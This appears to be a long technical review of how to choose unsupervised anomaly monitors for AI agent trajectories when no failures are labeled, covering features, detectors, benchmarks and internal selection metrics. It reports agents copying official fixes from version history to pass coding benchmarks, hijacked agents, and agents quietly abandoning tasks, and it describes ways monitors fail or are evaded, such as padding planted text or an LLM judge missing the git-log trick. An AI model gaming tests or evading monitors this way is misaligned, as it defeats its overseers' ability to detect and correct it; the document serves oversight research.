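# Choosing behavioural anomaly monitors for AI agents when no incidents are labeled

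## Agent trajectories, anomaly monitors and the missing labels

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It searches files, runs commands or changes database records, reads the results, and decides what to do next. Many operators let agents work without a person checking every run, and want software that picks out the runs worth checking. A behavioural anomaly monitor does this by comparing each run with other runs and flagging any that look unusual, so nobody has to describe the failure in advance.

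There are many ways to build such a monitor, and different methods flag different runs as unusual. The usual way to choose among them is to count how many confirmed past failures each one catches. A confirmed failure is a run that a person has reviewed and judged to be misbehaviour or malfunction, and operators often have few or none. Researchers have proposed substitutes: quality metrics computed from the scores alone, artificial failures, selectors trained on older labeled tasks, ensembles, pretrained detectors, and small amounts of human review. They have tested most of these on tables of numbers and time series, and much less on agents.

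### From a run to an alert

The full record of one run is its trajectory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write it as

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)},

where I is the task instruction and each step t consists of the agent's reasoning rₜ, its action aₜ (usually a tool call) and the result oₜ. The trajectory below is invented, but the trick in it is real. On SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks agents to fix known software bugs, some agents looked up the official fix in the project's version history, as Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan recount in *Hodoscope* (2026). The task here is to make a date parser accept 29 February.

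| Step | Reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the parser | Search the code | One matching file |
| 2 | See how it treats leap years | Read the file | 80 lines of code |
| 3 | Check recent changes | `git log` | A list of changes, one titled "Fix leap-day bug" |
| 4 | Look at that change | `git show` | The official fix |
| 5 | Apply it | Edit the file | Saved |
| 6 | Confirm | Run the tests | All pass |

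A monitor first turns the trajectory into numbers, called its representation. Suppose it counts steps, file edits and commands that read the version history. Over a few hundred past runs that went well, the averages are 14, 3 and 0.2, with standard deviations of 4, 1 and 0.5. This run has 6, 1 and 2, so it is 2 standard deviations below average on steps, 2 below on edits and 3.6 above on history commands. A detector then combines those numbers into one anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual runs. A simple detector takes the root mean square of the three distances, which here is √((4 + 4 + 12.96)/3), or about 2.6. Finally, the operator sets an alert threshold. If nine in ten of the good runs score below 1.6 and the threshold is set there, this run raises an alert. About one in ten good runs will too, and that share is the false alarm rate.

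In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a monitor of the same form for simulated customer-service agents. Instead of three counts, it uses the agent's internal activations at each step, a vector h of several thousand numbers. Each step's score is ‖(h − μ)/σ‖/√d, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of h over successful runs and d is the number of entries in h. A run's score is its highest step score. Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold so that a tenth of the successful runs would exceed it.

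Neither procedure specifies version history as a way to cheat. A hand-written rule would have to, and in effect so would an LLM judge, a second language model that reads and rates the run. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a real `git log` action of this kind, the model called it "a routine investigation step" and flagged it only after they had described the exploit.

This is a better reason to use anomaly monitors alongside rules and judges than to use them instead. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an interview study on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, reports one expert's view that anomaly detection is the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before. It also reports that in cybersecurity, hand-written signatures of known threats have historically worked better than automated anomaly flags. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*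 describes a product that combines the two approaches. Lightweight statistical detectors filter the traffic, then a reasoning step examines the flagged sessions for named threats such as tool misuse and privilege abuse. Sessions that the statistical detectors don't flag never reach the reasoning step, so choosing good detectors still matters.

### What "the best candidate" means

A candidate is a detector with one particular choice of hyperparameters, the settings fixed before it runs. The candidates together form the pool. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2021) poses the selection problem as finding the candidate that performs best on a given dataset without using any labels. For agents, the operator has a set of unlabeled trajectories and wants the candidate that would rank the real failures highest, but doesn't know which trajectories are failures.

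As a small example of how to measure that, suppose a candidate monitor ranks ten trajectories from most to least unusual, and a reviewer then reads all ten and finds three failures.

| Rank | Reviewer's verdict | Precision down to here | Recall down to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Normal | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Normal | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Failure | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | Normal | 0.40 | 0.67 |
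| 6 | Normal | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Normal | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 8 | Failure | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 9 | Normal | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | Normal | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that raise an alert. With a threshold just below rank 4, precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3. Average precision (AP) needs no threshold. It averages the precision at each rank where a failure appears, which here gives (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.375)/3 = 0.625. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ordering of a long list scores about the base rate, the share of all trajectories that are real failures.

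Many studies of agents instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure outscores a randomly chosen normal run, so guessing gives about 0.5. In the table, a failure outscores a normal run in 14 of the 21 possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. Another candidate that ranks the same three failures 2nd, 3rd and 5th would have a lower AP, 0.59, but a higher AUROC, 0.81. A reviewer with time for five runs would also find all three failures with it, instead of two. So even when every run is labeled, the best candidate depends on how the operator will use the ranking.

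AP also depends on the base rate, so values from test sets with different proportions of anomalies are not comparable. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. Real hijacks are probably far rarer, and at a 2% attack rate one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 0.076. Time-series researchers often use VUS-PR, a relative of AP that tolerates small timing errors. Müller (2025), in *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, points out that measures in this family ignore how late a detection comes, which matters when someone is waiting for the alert.

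A choice that works well on one set of logs can work badly on another. Zhong and colleagues used labels to find the best cluster-size setting for HDBSCAN, a clustering method, on three sets of agent logs, and got 128, 256 and 2. In tests on systems of several cooperating agents in *MAADBench* (2026), Isolation Forest beat random guessing but Local Outlier Factor did not. Isolation Forest, a common baseline, scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the rest. Local Outlier Factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

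A signal can even change direction between datasets. Naagarajan and Streif found that transcript length identified failed runs on airline tasks with an AUROC of 0.740, because failing agents worked longer before giving up. On retail tasks, failing runs were slightly shorter, and the same signal scored 0.456. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a score for unusual final states reached 0.711 on one collection of coding runs and 0.429 on another. LLM judges can also be unreliable. *MAADBench* used four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as untrained judges, and all four beat guessing, but the judge in Naagarajan and Streif's tests scored 0.433, which is worse than guessing.

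### Why the labels are missing

The simplest reason labels are missing is that incidents are rare. If one trajectory in a hundred contains a failure, a person who reads 200 random trajectories should expect to find two, which is hardly enough to compare candidate monitors. Operators of ordinary software have had this problem for years. Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) observe in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* that labeled training data are rarely available in practice, although supervised models do very well when they are.

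An operator also can't assume that every run without a complaint was a good one. Naagarajan and Streif study silent failures, in which the agent stops before the task is done, raises no error and ends with a polite message. They could identify these failures because their benchmark checks the final state of a database. Of their 660 runs, 596 failed that check, so a detector trained on all of them would have learned to treat failure as normal. They built their reference from the 64 successes instead, which an operator can do only where later events show that a run went well. It is less clear how much a few unnoticed failures would harm a detector. Nyyssölä and colleagues note that finding anomaly-free data takes extra effort, and in their tests that effort improved supervised detectors but not unsupervised ones.

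Public data supply few of the missing labels. Liu and colleagues found that existing collections of agent runs consist largely of expert demonstrations, with hardly any annotated failures, so they had to create failures by corrupting good runs.

Labels can also become outdated when operators change the agent. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) reports that detectors trained on runs of a single language model were 92.7% accurate on that model but 49.2% accurate on others, no better than chance. An operator who switches models after a month of labeling incidents might have to start again.

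### Two operators with the same logs

Even a large set of unlabeled trajectories may not be enough to identify the right candidate monitor. A small thought experiment shows why.

A hosting company and a benchmark maintainer hold identical logs of the same coding agent. The company pays for every token the agent produces, so it counts runaway loops as failures, but it lets the agent read version history. The maintainer accepts long runs but counts every copied fix as a failure. The pool contains two candidate detectors, L, which scores trajectories by their length, and C, which scores them by how unusual their commands are. Under the company's definition of failure, L has an average precision (AP) of 0.9 and C has 0.1, and under the maintainer's these values are reversed.

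A label-free selection rule uses only the logs and the candidates' scores. These are the same for both operators, so the rule gives both the same detector. If it picks L, the company gets 0.9 and the maintainer gets 0.1. If it picks C, the scores are reversed, and the average is 0.5 in both cases. If the rule picks L at random with probability p, the expected scores are 0.1 + 0.8p for the company and 0.9 − 0.8p for the maintainer, which still average 0.5. More logs would not help, because both operators would receive the same extra logs. Each operator could get 0.9 by specifying what it counts as failure.

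The numbers in this example are contrived. A detector that combined L and C might do better than 0.5 for both operators, and always picking L would average 0.74 if four in five operators resembled the hosting company. But "most operators worry about loops" is an assumption about failures that came from outside the logs. Any method that beats 0.5 at picking between the two relies on a similar assumption, whether or not its designers wrote it down. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) states the assumption behind the whole field unusually plainly: one looks for statistical outliers "and hope[s] that those outliers are anomalies".

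Better statistics would not remove the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even someone who knew the data's true probability distribution could divide the possibilities into a normal 95% and an anomalous 5% in infinitely many ways. The usual choice is to call the least dense regions anomalous, but which regions are least dense depends on how the data are represented. If an invertible function f re-encodes a single measurement x, the density at f(x) is the old density divided by |f′(x)|, so stretching the scale where runs are common makes them look sparse. With a suitable f, every run has the same density and no outliers remain. Even the choice between recording a run's length in tokens or in the logarithm of tokens affects density in this way. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022)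 gives a related result for classifiers. Without assumptions about the classifier or how the data have shifted, no method of estimating accuracy from unlabeled data works in every case, because the same unlabeled data can fit two different error rates.

Pimentel, Monteiro and colleagues (2018) came close to running the thought experiment in *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection*, using images of handwritten digits. They first defined the anomalies as a small group of about 600 mislabeled zeros. A detector built on a classifier ranked most of these among its top 800 images, while one built on an autoencoder (a network that compresses each image and tries to restore it) ranked 30 of them there. They then redefined the anomalies as the digits that a weak classifier gets wrong. This time the autoencoder-based detector did well and the classifier-based one gave disappointing results. The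 argument strictly requires identical datasets, and these two differed slightly, but they came from the same collection of digits.

Müller, who works at Microsoft, also argues from industrial practice that whether an event is an anomaly depends on the application and can't be determined from the signal alone. For example, when a grocery chain monitors its refrigerators, a brief spike in temperature readings matters to the maintenance team because the sensor is probably broken. The logistics team can ignore it because food does not warm and cool that fast. Similarly, for agents, Liu and colleagues class a run as anomalous if it completes its task with redundant steps, but many operators would call that run a success.

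Measuring everything to catch both kinds of failure can make a monitor worse at detecting either. In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) model normal data that vary independently along d attributes, with the anomalies that matter shifted along only one. At a fixed false alarm rate, the detector's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as attributes are added. They saw the same pattern in a small medical dataset, where detection improved as they added the four most relevant attributes and got worse with each of the other four. The theorem weighs all attributes equally. A designer who knew which ones mattered would weigh them differently, but the operator doesn't know which ones matter.

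### Do real failures have something in common?

One obvious objection is that real operators are not arbitrary. Agents may fail in a limited number of ways, and if those failures leave similar traces across operators, a rule for selecting monitors can use that similarity, and the example of the two operators has little practical importance.

*OpenClawBench* (2026) describes a detector fine-tuned on labeled runs from five language models and then tested on a sixth. It reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 0.767, against 0.793 when its training included the sixth model. Naagarajan and Streif's activation distance scored 0.783 on airline tasks and 0.794 on retail tasks, although transcript length changed direction as a signal between those two domains. When they used failure labels to tune a combination of signals, AUROC rose only from 0.859 to 0.862.

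Both studies, however, kept the definition of failure fixed. *OpenClawBench* gave its sixth model the same kind of tool tasks and used the same labeling scheme. Naagarajan and Streif judged every run by the final state of the database, and their reference set of known successes already contains information about what the operator wants. These results help someone who changes the agent and keeps the same definition of failure, but they do not help a selection rule distinguish the hosting company from the maintainer.

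Some shared regularities also turn out to be artifacts of one benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of hijacked agent runs, and tested them on recorded runs from another hijacking benchmark, AgentDojo. None ranked the hijacked runs better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52). An LLM monitor trained on neither benchmark scored 0.930. The monitor was prompted to check whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. This written assumption about what failure looks like transferred better here than anything the trained detectors had learned.

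Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, want researchers to state such assumptions from the start. They show that a trivial detector, which scores each point by the fraction of its features below the 5% or above the 95% quantile, came second of five methods on ADBench, a large collection of tabular datasets, with no statistically significant difference from recent deep-learning detectors. Yet it cannot find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, and averages over unrelated datasets hide such failures. They would instead group applications into scenarios that share structural properties: type of anomaly, expected base rate, kind of data, time available, and whether missed failures or false alarms are worse. Fraud and network intrusion would fall into one scenario, since in both somebody hides the anomaly on purpose,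 and hijacked agents plausibly belong there too. They claim only that success on one dataset would then be evidence about others in the same scenario, which is still more than a pooled benchmark offers.

The proposal is the most defensible form of the reply, but to choose a scenario the operator must already know what type of anomaly to expect. That is a reasonable requirement for loops, hijacks or abandoned tasks, but the operator can't meet it for misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

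Müller also points out that a signal that cannot show which anomalies matter may still narrow the observations to a manageable set that includes them. If one observation in 100,000 is anomalous and half of those matter to a given team, precision cannot exceed 0.5, but the team still avoids reading nearly all the observations. The hosting company and the maintainer could both use such a monitor, each accepting the other's failures as false alarms. This works as long as there are few ways of being unusual, but agents have many, and Zhong and colleagues caution that much distinctive behaviour is just a legitimate difference in strategy.

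## Turning a trajectory into an anomaly score

The monitor in the leap-day example flagged the copied fix mainly because someone had chosen to count commands that read the version history. If it had counted only steps and edits, the run would have looked like many easy bug fixes, which are also short and have few edits. Before they pick a detector, operators choose which features to record, whether to score single steps, whole runs or groups of agents, and which past runs count as normal. Two monitors can therefore use the same detector with the same settings and still flag different runs.

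### Steps, runs and groups of agents

A monitor that scores each step can raise an alert while the agent is still working. Liu and colleagues designed theirs to halt the agent before it takes another step. Scoring a whole run uses more evidence but usually produces a score only after the run ends. In systems of several agents, the unit scored can be a conversation. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a detector that compares each agent with a vector for the theme of its dialogue. The detector learns from normal dialogues to match agents to their own dialogue's theme and not to the themes of others. An agent that pursues something different from the rest then matches the theme poorly, but if most of the agents deviated together, the theme would presumably shift with them and make them harder to detect.

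Runs differ in length, and most detectors need a fixed number of inputs, so a run-level monitor has to combine the steps. A common method turns the text of each step into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then averages the embeddings. This can hide a single bad step. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, with ordinary steps at (1, 0) and a bad step at (0, 1), a run of 99 ordinary steps and one bad step would average (0.99, 0.01), which is very close to the average for a run with no bad steps.

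| Run of ten steps | Average embedding | Distance of the average from (1, 0) | Largest distance of any one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary steps | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Nine ordinary steps and a bad one | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| Ten harmless steps on an unfamiliar task, each at (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Averaging the step distances makes the harmless run look twice as unusual as the run with the bad step, but using the largest single-step distance makes the bad run look five times as unusual as the harmless one.

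Averaging also smooths out random variation between steps, which makes up for part of the loss. Suppose ordinary steps vary independently with standard deviation σ, and one bad step among n lies Δ from their mean. The bad step moves the run's average by Δ/n, and the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the run is Δ/(σ√n) standard deviations from normal. For a bad step 4σ away, that is 2 standard deviations in a run of four steps, 1 in a run of sixteen, and 0.4 in a run of a hundred.

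Taking the largest step score instead works badly when a failure shifts many steps slightly. If all sixteen steps of a run are off by 1σ, their average is 4 of its own standard deviations from normal, but the largest of the sixteen typically rises only from about 1.8σ to 2.8σ. Naagarajan and Streif found datasets that favoured each method. On one set of customer-service runs, where a single step in which the agent gives up tends to dominate, scoring by the largest step gave an AUROC of 0.810 and averaging gave 0.651. On one set of arithmetic problems, where a wrong answer disturbs several steps slightly, averaging did better, at 0.840 against 0.809. They had committed to the maximum in advance, but it was best or tied on only 3 of 13 datasets, which an operator without labels could not have found out.

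Other summaries keep some of the information that an average loses. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Okabe et al., 2026) uses both the average and the standard deviation of the step embeddings, and also keeps the first, middle and last steps separately. In the table above, the standard deviation is (0.3, 0.3) for the run with the bad step and zero for the other two. The paper uses this summary to choose a cost-efficient set of tests for coding agents, so the idea is promising for anomaly detection but not yet tested there.

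### What to record about each run

The operator's access limits which features a monitor can use. *TraceAegis* (2025) relies only on the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which an operator can collect at a network gateway without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning. The activations that Naagarajan and Streif use are available only to someone who can read the model's internal state. Log layouts and tool names also differ between models. *OpenClawBench* converts all logs to one format before labeling, so that differences in logging aren't mistaken for differences in behaviour.

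Counts are the easiest features to compute. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, reduced each run to 16 features covering tokens, latency, the path through agents and tools, prompts, and the model in use. The numbers of tools, agents and steps were the highest-ranked features for both detectors they examined. But their labeling rule called a run anomalous if it used any agent or tool more than once, so these counts nearly restate the label. In the larger of their two datasets, about half of the anomalous runs (1,484 of 2,921) contained such a repeat. The failures the detectors missed tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without repeating a call or raising an error.

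Counts of particular tools also stop working when an agent gets new tools. Abbasi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on labeled hijacks, using ten general features such as run length and the variety of tools. Adding a count for each known tool raised its AUROC from 0.830 to 0.879. They then hid tool names at test time to imitate new tools. The gain was gone by the time about half of the calls went to unfamiliar tools, and with no familiar tools, the model with tool counts scored 0.787. A run that uses only new tools has a count of zero for every known tool, and in their tests on unfamiliar domains these zeros pushed every run's score towards "attack". Randomly setting tool counts to zero during training removed most of the problem.

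An attacker may also control a feature. In the same tests, much of the signal came from the length of tool results, which an attacker can change by planting longer or shorter instructions. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the share of hijacks that the larger model caught fell from 0.771 to 0.033. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still have worked on the agent.

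The text of a call can reveal an attack that leaves the sequence of tools unchanged. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained several kinds of model on labeled attacks. With tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments, AUROC was around 0.64 for every model. With embeddings of the arguments and responses, it was at least about 0.89. Zavrak tested only on tasks that were not used for training. A random split would have raised the 0.64 to 0.898, because each task uses its own tools and a model can memorise them. However, the attacked runs all came from one language model and the normal runs from eight, so the higher score with embeddings may partly reflect that language model's writing style.

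Text features can also depend on who else is in the transcript. Naagarajan and Streif scored runs by how far the agent's text lay from the text of successful runs. The AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a smaller open model did, although the agent was the same. Distances between activations gave 0.781 and 0.810, respectively.

### Which runs count as normal

A reference set built only from successful runs can still contain abnormal behaviour. In *OpenClawBench*, 2,904 (9.33%) of the 31,135 runs that passed their task's check received an anomaly label, for example because the agent ignored errors or wrote data before resolving an ambiguity.

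The effect of failures in the reference set depends on the features. When Naagarajan and Streif mixed in failures until they made up 30% of the set, the activation detector's AUROC barely changed, from 0.842 to 0.849, while the text detector's fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The activation detector's reference was built from individual steps, and most steps of a failing run are ordinary, so the failures hardly changed it. The text detector used one vector per run, and each failure's give-up message became part of its reference.

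The reference set can be small, at least for activations, where five successful runs gave nearly the same AUROC as 21. But it needs to be current. Changing how randomly the agent sampled its words lowered AUROC from 0.818 to 0.793, and rebuilding the reference from new runs raised it to 0.814. An operator should also avoid testing a monitor on the runs that define normal for it. When Naagarajan and Streif removed each successful run from the reference before scoring it, AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.781.

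*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a coding agent's session with examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. Its central finding is that the choice of examples affected accuracy more than the embedding model or the method of combining similarities did. But some of the examples are mistakes that users flagged, so the monitor already uses a few labels.

### How the main types of detector score a run

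Once each run is a list of numbers, most detectors apply one of four ideas. They are easiest to see on the leap-day run, which has 6 steps, 1 edit and 2 history commands.

Isolation Forest builds many trees, making each split at a random point on one feature. Few other runs contain two history commands, so a split on that feature soon isolates this run. If h is the average number of splits needed to isolate a run and c is the number expected for a typical run, the score is 2^(−h/c). With trees built on 256 runs, c is about 10.2, so a run that takes 4 splits to isolate scores 0.76 and a typical run scores 0.5. The method needs little tuning, which is why *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) keeps it fixed while comparing features.

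Neighbour-based detectors measure how far a run is from the most similar past runs. The simplest uses the distance to the k-th nearest run as the score, and Local Outlier Factor adjusts for how crowded that neighbourhood is. The leap-day run scores high if no past run combined so few edits with so much reading of the version history.

One-class detectors learn a boundary around the normal runs. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) fits a flexible one. Support vector data description (SVDD) fits a small sphere around most of the data and scores a run by its distance from the centre. Deep SVDD does the same after passing the data through a neural network.

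Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, which compresses a run x and restores it as x̂. The score is the error ‖x − x̂‖². This score can catch odd combinations of ordinary values. For example, if longer runs usually contain more edits, the network can store length and edit count as a single number. It will then restore a long run with no edits badly, even though long runs and runs with no edits are each common on their own.

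Detectors built on these ideas can give very different results on the same data. *MAADBench* gave six such detectors the same features for each agent step: timings, token counts, and an embedding of all the text so far.

| Detector | Idea | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Local Outlier Factor | Neighbours | 0.378 |
| k nearest neighbours | Neighbours | 0.488 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | 0.511 |
| Isolation Forest | Isolation | 0.543 |
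| Deep SVDD | One-class | 0.592 |
| One-class SVM | One-class | 0.600 |

The autoencoder and the two one-class detectors had an advantage because they were trained only on normal steps. Local Outlier Factor did so much worse than guessing that reversing its ranking would have given 0.622, the best result in the table, but an operator would need labels to know to reverse it.

### Trajectory Guard

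*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) gives the fullest account of moving from a standard detector to one designed for agents. It works through three hypotheses about what makes a run anomalous.

The data came from two public collections: Galileo, where a run is a list of plain-language commands, and AgentAlign, where it is a list of structured tool calls. Advani trained on 5,752 good runs and kept 1,015 for validation. The main test set had another 1,000 good runs and 836 anomalies, which GPT-5 made by inserting one to three invalid steps into good runs. In one example, the agent closes the music app halfway through looking up new releases and music charts.

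The first hypothesis was that anomalous runs are outliers among embeddings. Advani averaged the step embeddings of each run and applied three standard detectors: Isolation Forest, a one-class SVM and a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input to a probability distribution. None reached an F1 of 0.70. Advani's explanation was that averaging diluted the bad steps.

The second hypothesis was that an anomalous run doesn't fit its task. Advani fine-tuned an embedding model to place each run near the description of its own task. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the model transferred badly between the two formats and ignored the order of steps.

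Trajectory Guard, the final version, checks both the fit to the task and the sequence of steps. One part of the network turns the task description into a vector t of 128 numbers. A recurrent network, which reads the steps in order and updates a running summary, turns the run into another 128-number vector s. A second recurrent network then tries to rebuild the original steps from s. Training minimises

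L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction.

The contrastive loss compares the distance d between a task t and its own run s with the distance between t and another run s′ from the same batch of 16. In its standard form, the loss is max(0, d(t, s) − d(t, s′) + 1), so it is zero only when t is closer to s than to s′ by at least 1. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared error of the rebuilt steps. A run can therefore look anomalous because it suits a different task or because its steps don't follow a familiar pattern.

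The table compares the results on the 1,836 test runs with those of four LLM judges and a rule that flags every run.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 | Under 1 ms |
| One-class SVM | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 | – |
| Flag every run | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 | – |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 892 ms |
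| DeepSeek v3.2 as judge | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini as judge | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 603 ms |

F1 equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Flagging all 1,836 runs catches all 836 anomalies with a precision of 0.455, which gives an F1 of about 0.63. Isolation Forest and the one-class SVM scored lower, and their precision was no better than picking runs at random. The figures for Isolation Forest imply that it flagged about 78% of the good runs and only 70% of the anomalous ones.

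Any detector can reach 0.63 on this test if its threshold is low enough, so part of the gap between these two baselines and Trajectory Guard may come from poorly chosen thresholds. Advani set Trajectory Guard's threshold to maximise F1 on validation runs with generated anomalies. AUROC would have shown how well each detector ranks runs regardless of threshold, but Advani reports only precision, recall and F1.

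Trajectory Guard's main advantage over the judges is speed, since one judge matched its F1 and another exceeded it. It was 17 times faster than the fastest judge when run on a GPU. On a CPU it took 161 ms, still about three and a half times faster. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of good runs. If only 1% of runs contained failures, and its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, roughly one alert in six would be a real failure.

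Advani also trained versions with only one of the two losses. On the validation set, the contrastive loss alone gave an F1 of 0.82, the reconstruction loss alone gave 0.75, and both together gave 0.92. The reconstruction-only version processes the steps in sequence, yet it scored only a little above the 0.69 the variational autoencoder reached on averaged embeddings. The 0.75 and 0.69 come from different test sets, but the results suggest that averaging was only part of the problem and that comparing the run with its task helped more.

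Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more. Advani explains that the network compresses every run into 128 numbers, so it reconstructs long but valid runs badly and raises false alarms on them. This is a serious limit for agents that take dozens of steps.

It also complicates the results on real failures. Trajectory Guard flagged 92% of 184 logs from Who&When, a collection of multi-agent system failures, and 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from the security benchmark RAS-Eval. Neither test included normal runs, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and a rule that flagged every run would have scored 100%. Naagarajan and Streif report that the 58 hand-crafted logs in Who&When average about 52 steps, so Trajectory Guard might have flagged many of them just for being long. This would be easy to check for RAS-Eval, because Zavrak used 605 normal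 runs from the same benchmark.

### Features or detector?

Trajectory Guard changed the features and the detector together, so its results can't show which mattered more. Other studies changed one and kept the other nearly fixed.

| Study | Kept fixed | Changed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naagarajan and Streif | Distance from successful runs | Text embeddings to activations | 0.551 to 0.787 |
| Zavrak, with labels | Graph neural network | Metadata to text embeddings | 0.640 to 0.891 |
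| Zavrak, with labels | Text embeddings | Type of model | 0.891 to 0.975 |
| *MAADBench* | Timings, tokens and text embeddings | Six detectors | 0.378 to 0.600 |

Zavrak's results suggest that the features matter more than the model, since changing the features raised AUROC three times as much. The best result came from decision trees on pooled embeddings, the kind of summary that had failed in Advani's first experiment, so pooling evidently hadn't destroyed the signal. Training on labels let the trees select the useful dimensions from several hundred, whereas an unsupervised detector has to treat all of them as potentially important.

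Without labels, the choice of detector can matter as much as the choice of features. The six detectors in *MAADBench* differ by up to 0.22, about the same as the gain from text to activations in Naagarajan and Streif's tests. Richer features don't reliably help. *MAADBench* also tested three detectors, trained on normal data, that use a graph of the agents and their messages. One scored 0.702, better than all six in the earlier table, and the others scored 0.423 and 0.415.

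Isolation Forest's results can vary widely. In Pathak and colleagues' larger dataset, it had an F1 of about 0.92 (precision 0.87, recall 0.97), compared with 0.76 for flagging every run. In Advani's tests, it did worse than flagging every run. Much of the difference probably comes from counts of steps and calls and from a labeling rule based on repeated calls. Pathak and colleagues also used labeled runs to choose the detector's settings.

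Different features also catch different failures. At a 10% false alarm rate, Naagarajan and Streif's activation and text detectors caught the same 62 of 144 failures. Only the activation detector caught another 18, including calls with made-up order numbers that read like normal requests. Only the text detector caught another 28, including very short runs in which the agent handed the customer to a human straight away. Both missed the remaining 36.

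So an operator has good reason to try several feature sets as well as several detectors. Four feature sets and six detectors make 24 monitors before anyone varies a hyperparameter, and the operator has no confirmed failures to rank them by.

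## Judging detectors by internal metrics

One easy way to rank those 24 monitors is to use an internal metric, which takes the unlabeled runs and the scores a monitor has already given them, and returns one number for that monitor. The operator then deploys the monitor with the best number. Nobody has to review a run, invent a failure or collect older labeled tasks. The idea comes from clustering, where analysts have long judged groupings by how tight and well separated the groups are, without knowing the true classes.

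An internal metric is a selection rule that uses no labels, so it would give the hosting company and the benchmark maintainer the same monitor. It helps an operator only if the failures that operator cares about fit the metric's assumption. *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; the journal version of *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*) divides existing metrics into stand-alone metrics, which score one candidate at a time, and consensus metrics, which compare the candidates with one another.

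### Are the flagged runs easy to separate?

IREOS, short for Internal, Relative Evaluation of Outlier Solutions, rests on the assumption that outliers are easier to separate from the rest of the data than normal points are. Marques, Campello and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, measure this by training a separate classifier for each data point, with that point as one class and all the others as the second class. If the point lies far from the rest, a simple boundary with a wide margin will isolate it. If it lies in a crowd, the boundary has to bend tightly around it. A parameter γ controls how sharply the boundary can bend, and the classifier's output p(x, γ), between 0 and 1, measures how clearly it has isolated the point x. A candidate's value is

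IREOS = (1/m) Σₗ [ Σⱼ wⱼ p(xⱼ, γₗ) / Σⱼ wⱼ ],

where γ₁ to γₘ are m values from zero up to a maximum, and wⱼ is the candidate's score for point j, rescaled to a probability of being an outlier. The result is the average separability of the points, weighted by how anomalous the candidate thinks each one is.

Suppose three runs have separabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, averaged over γ. A candidate that gives them weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 scores (0.9 + 0.25)/1.5, or about 0.77. A candidate that swaps the first two weights scores (0.45 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.63, so the operator would choose the first candidate.

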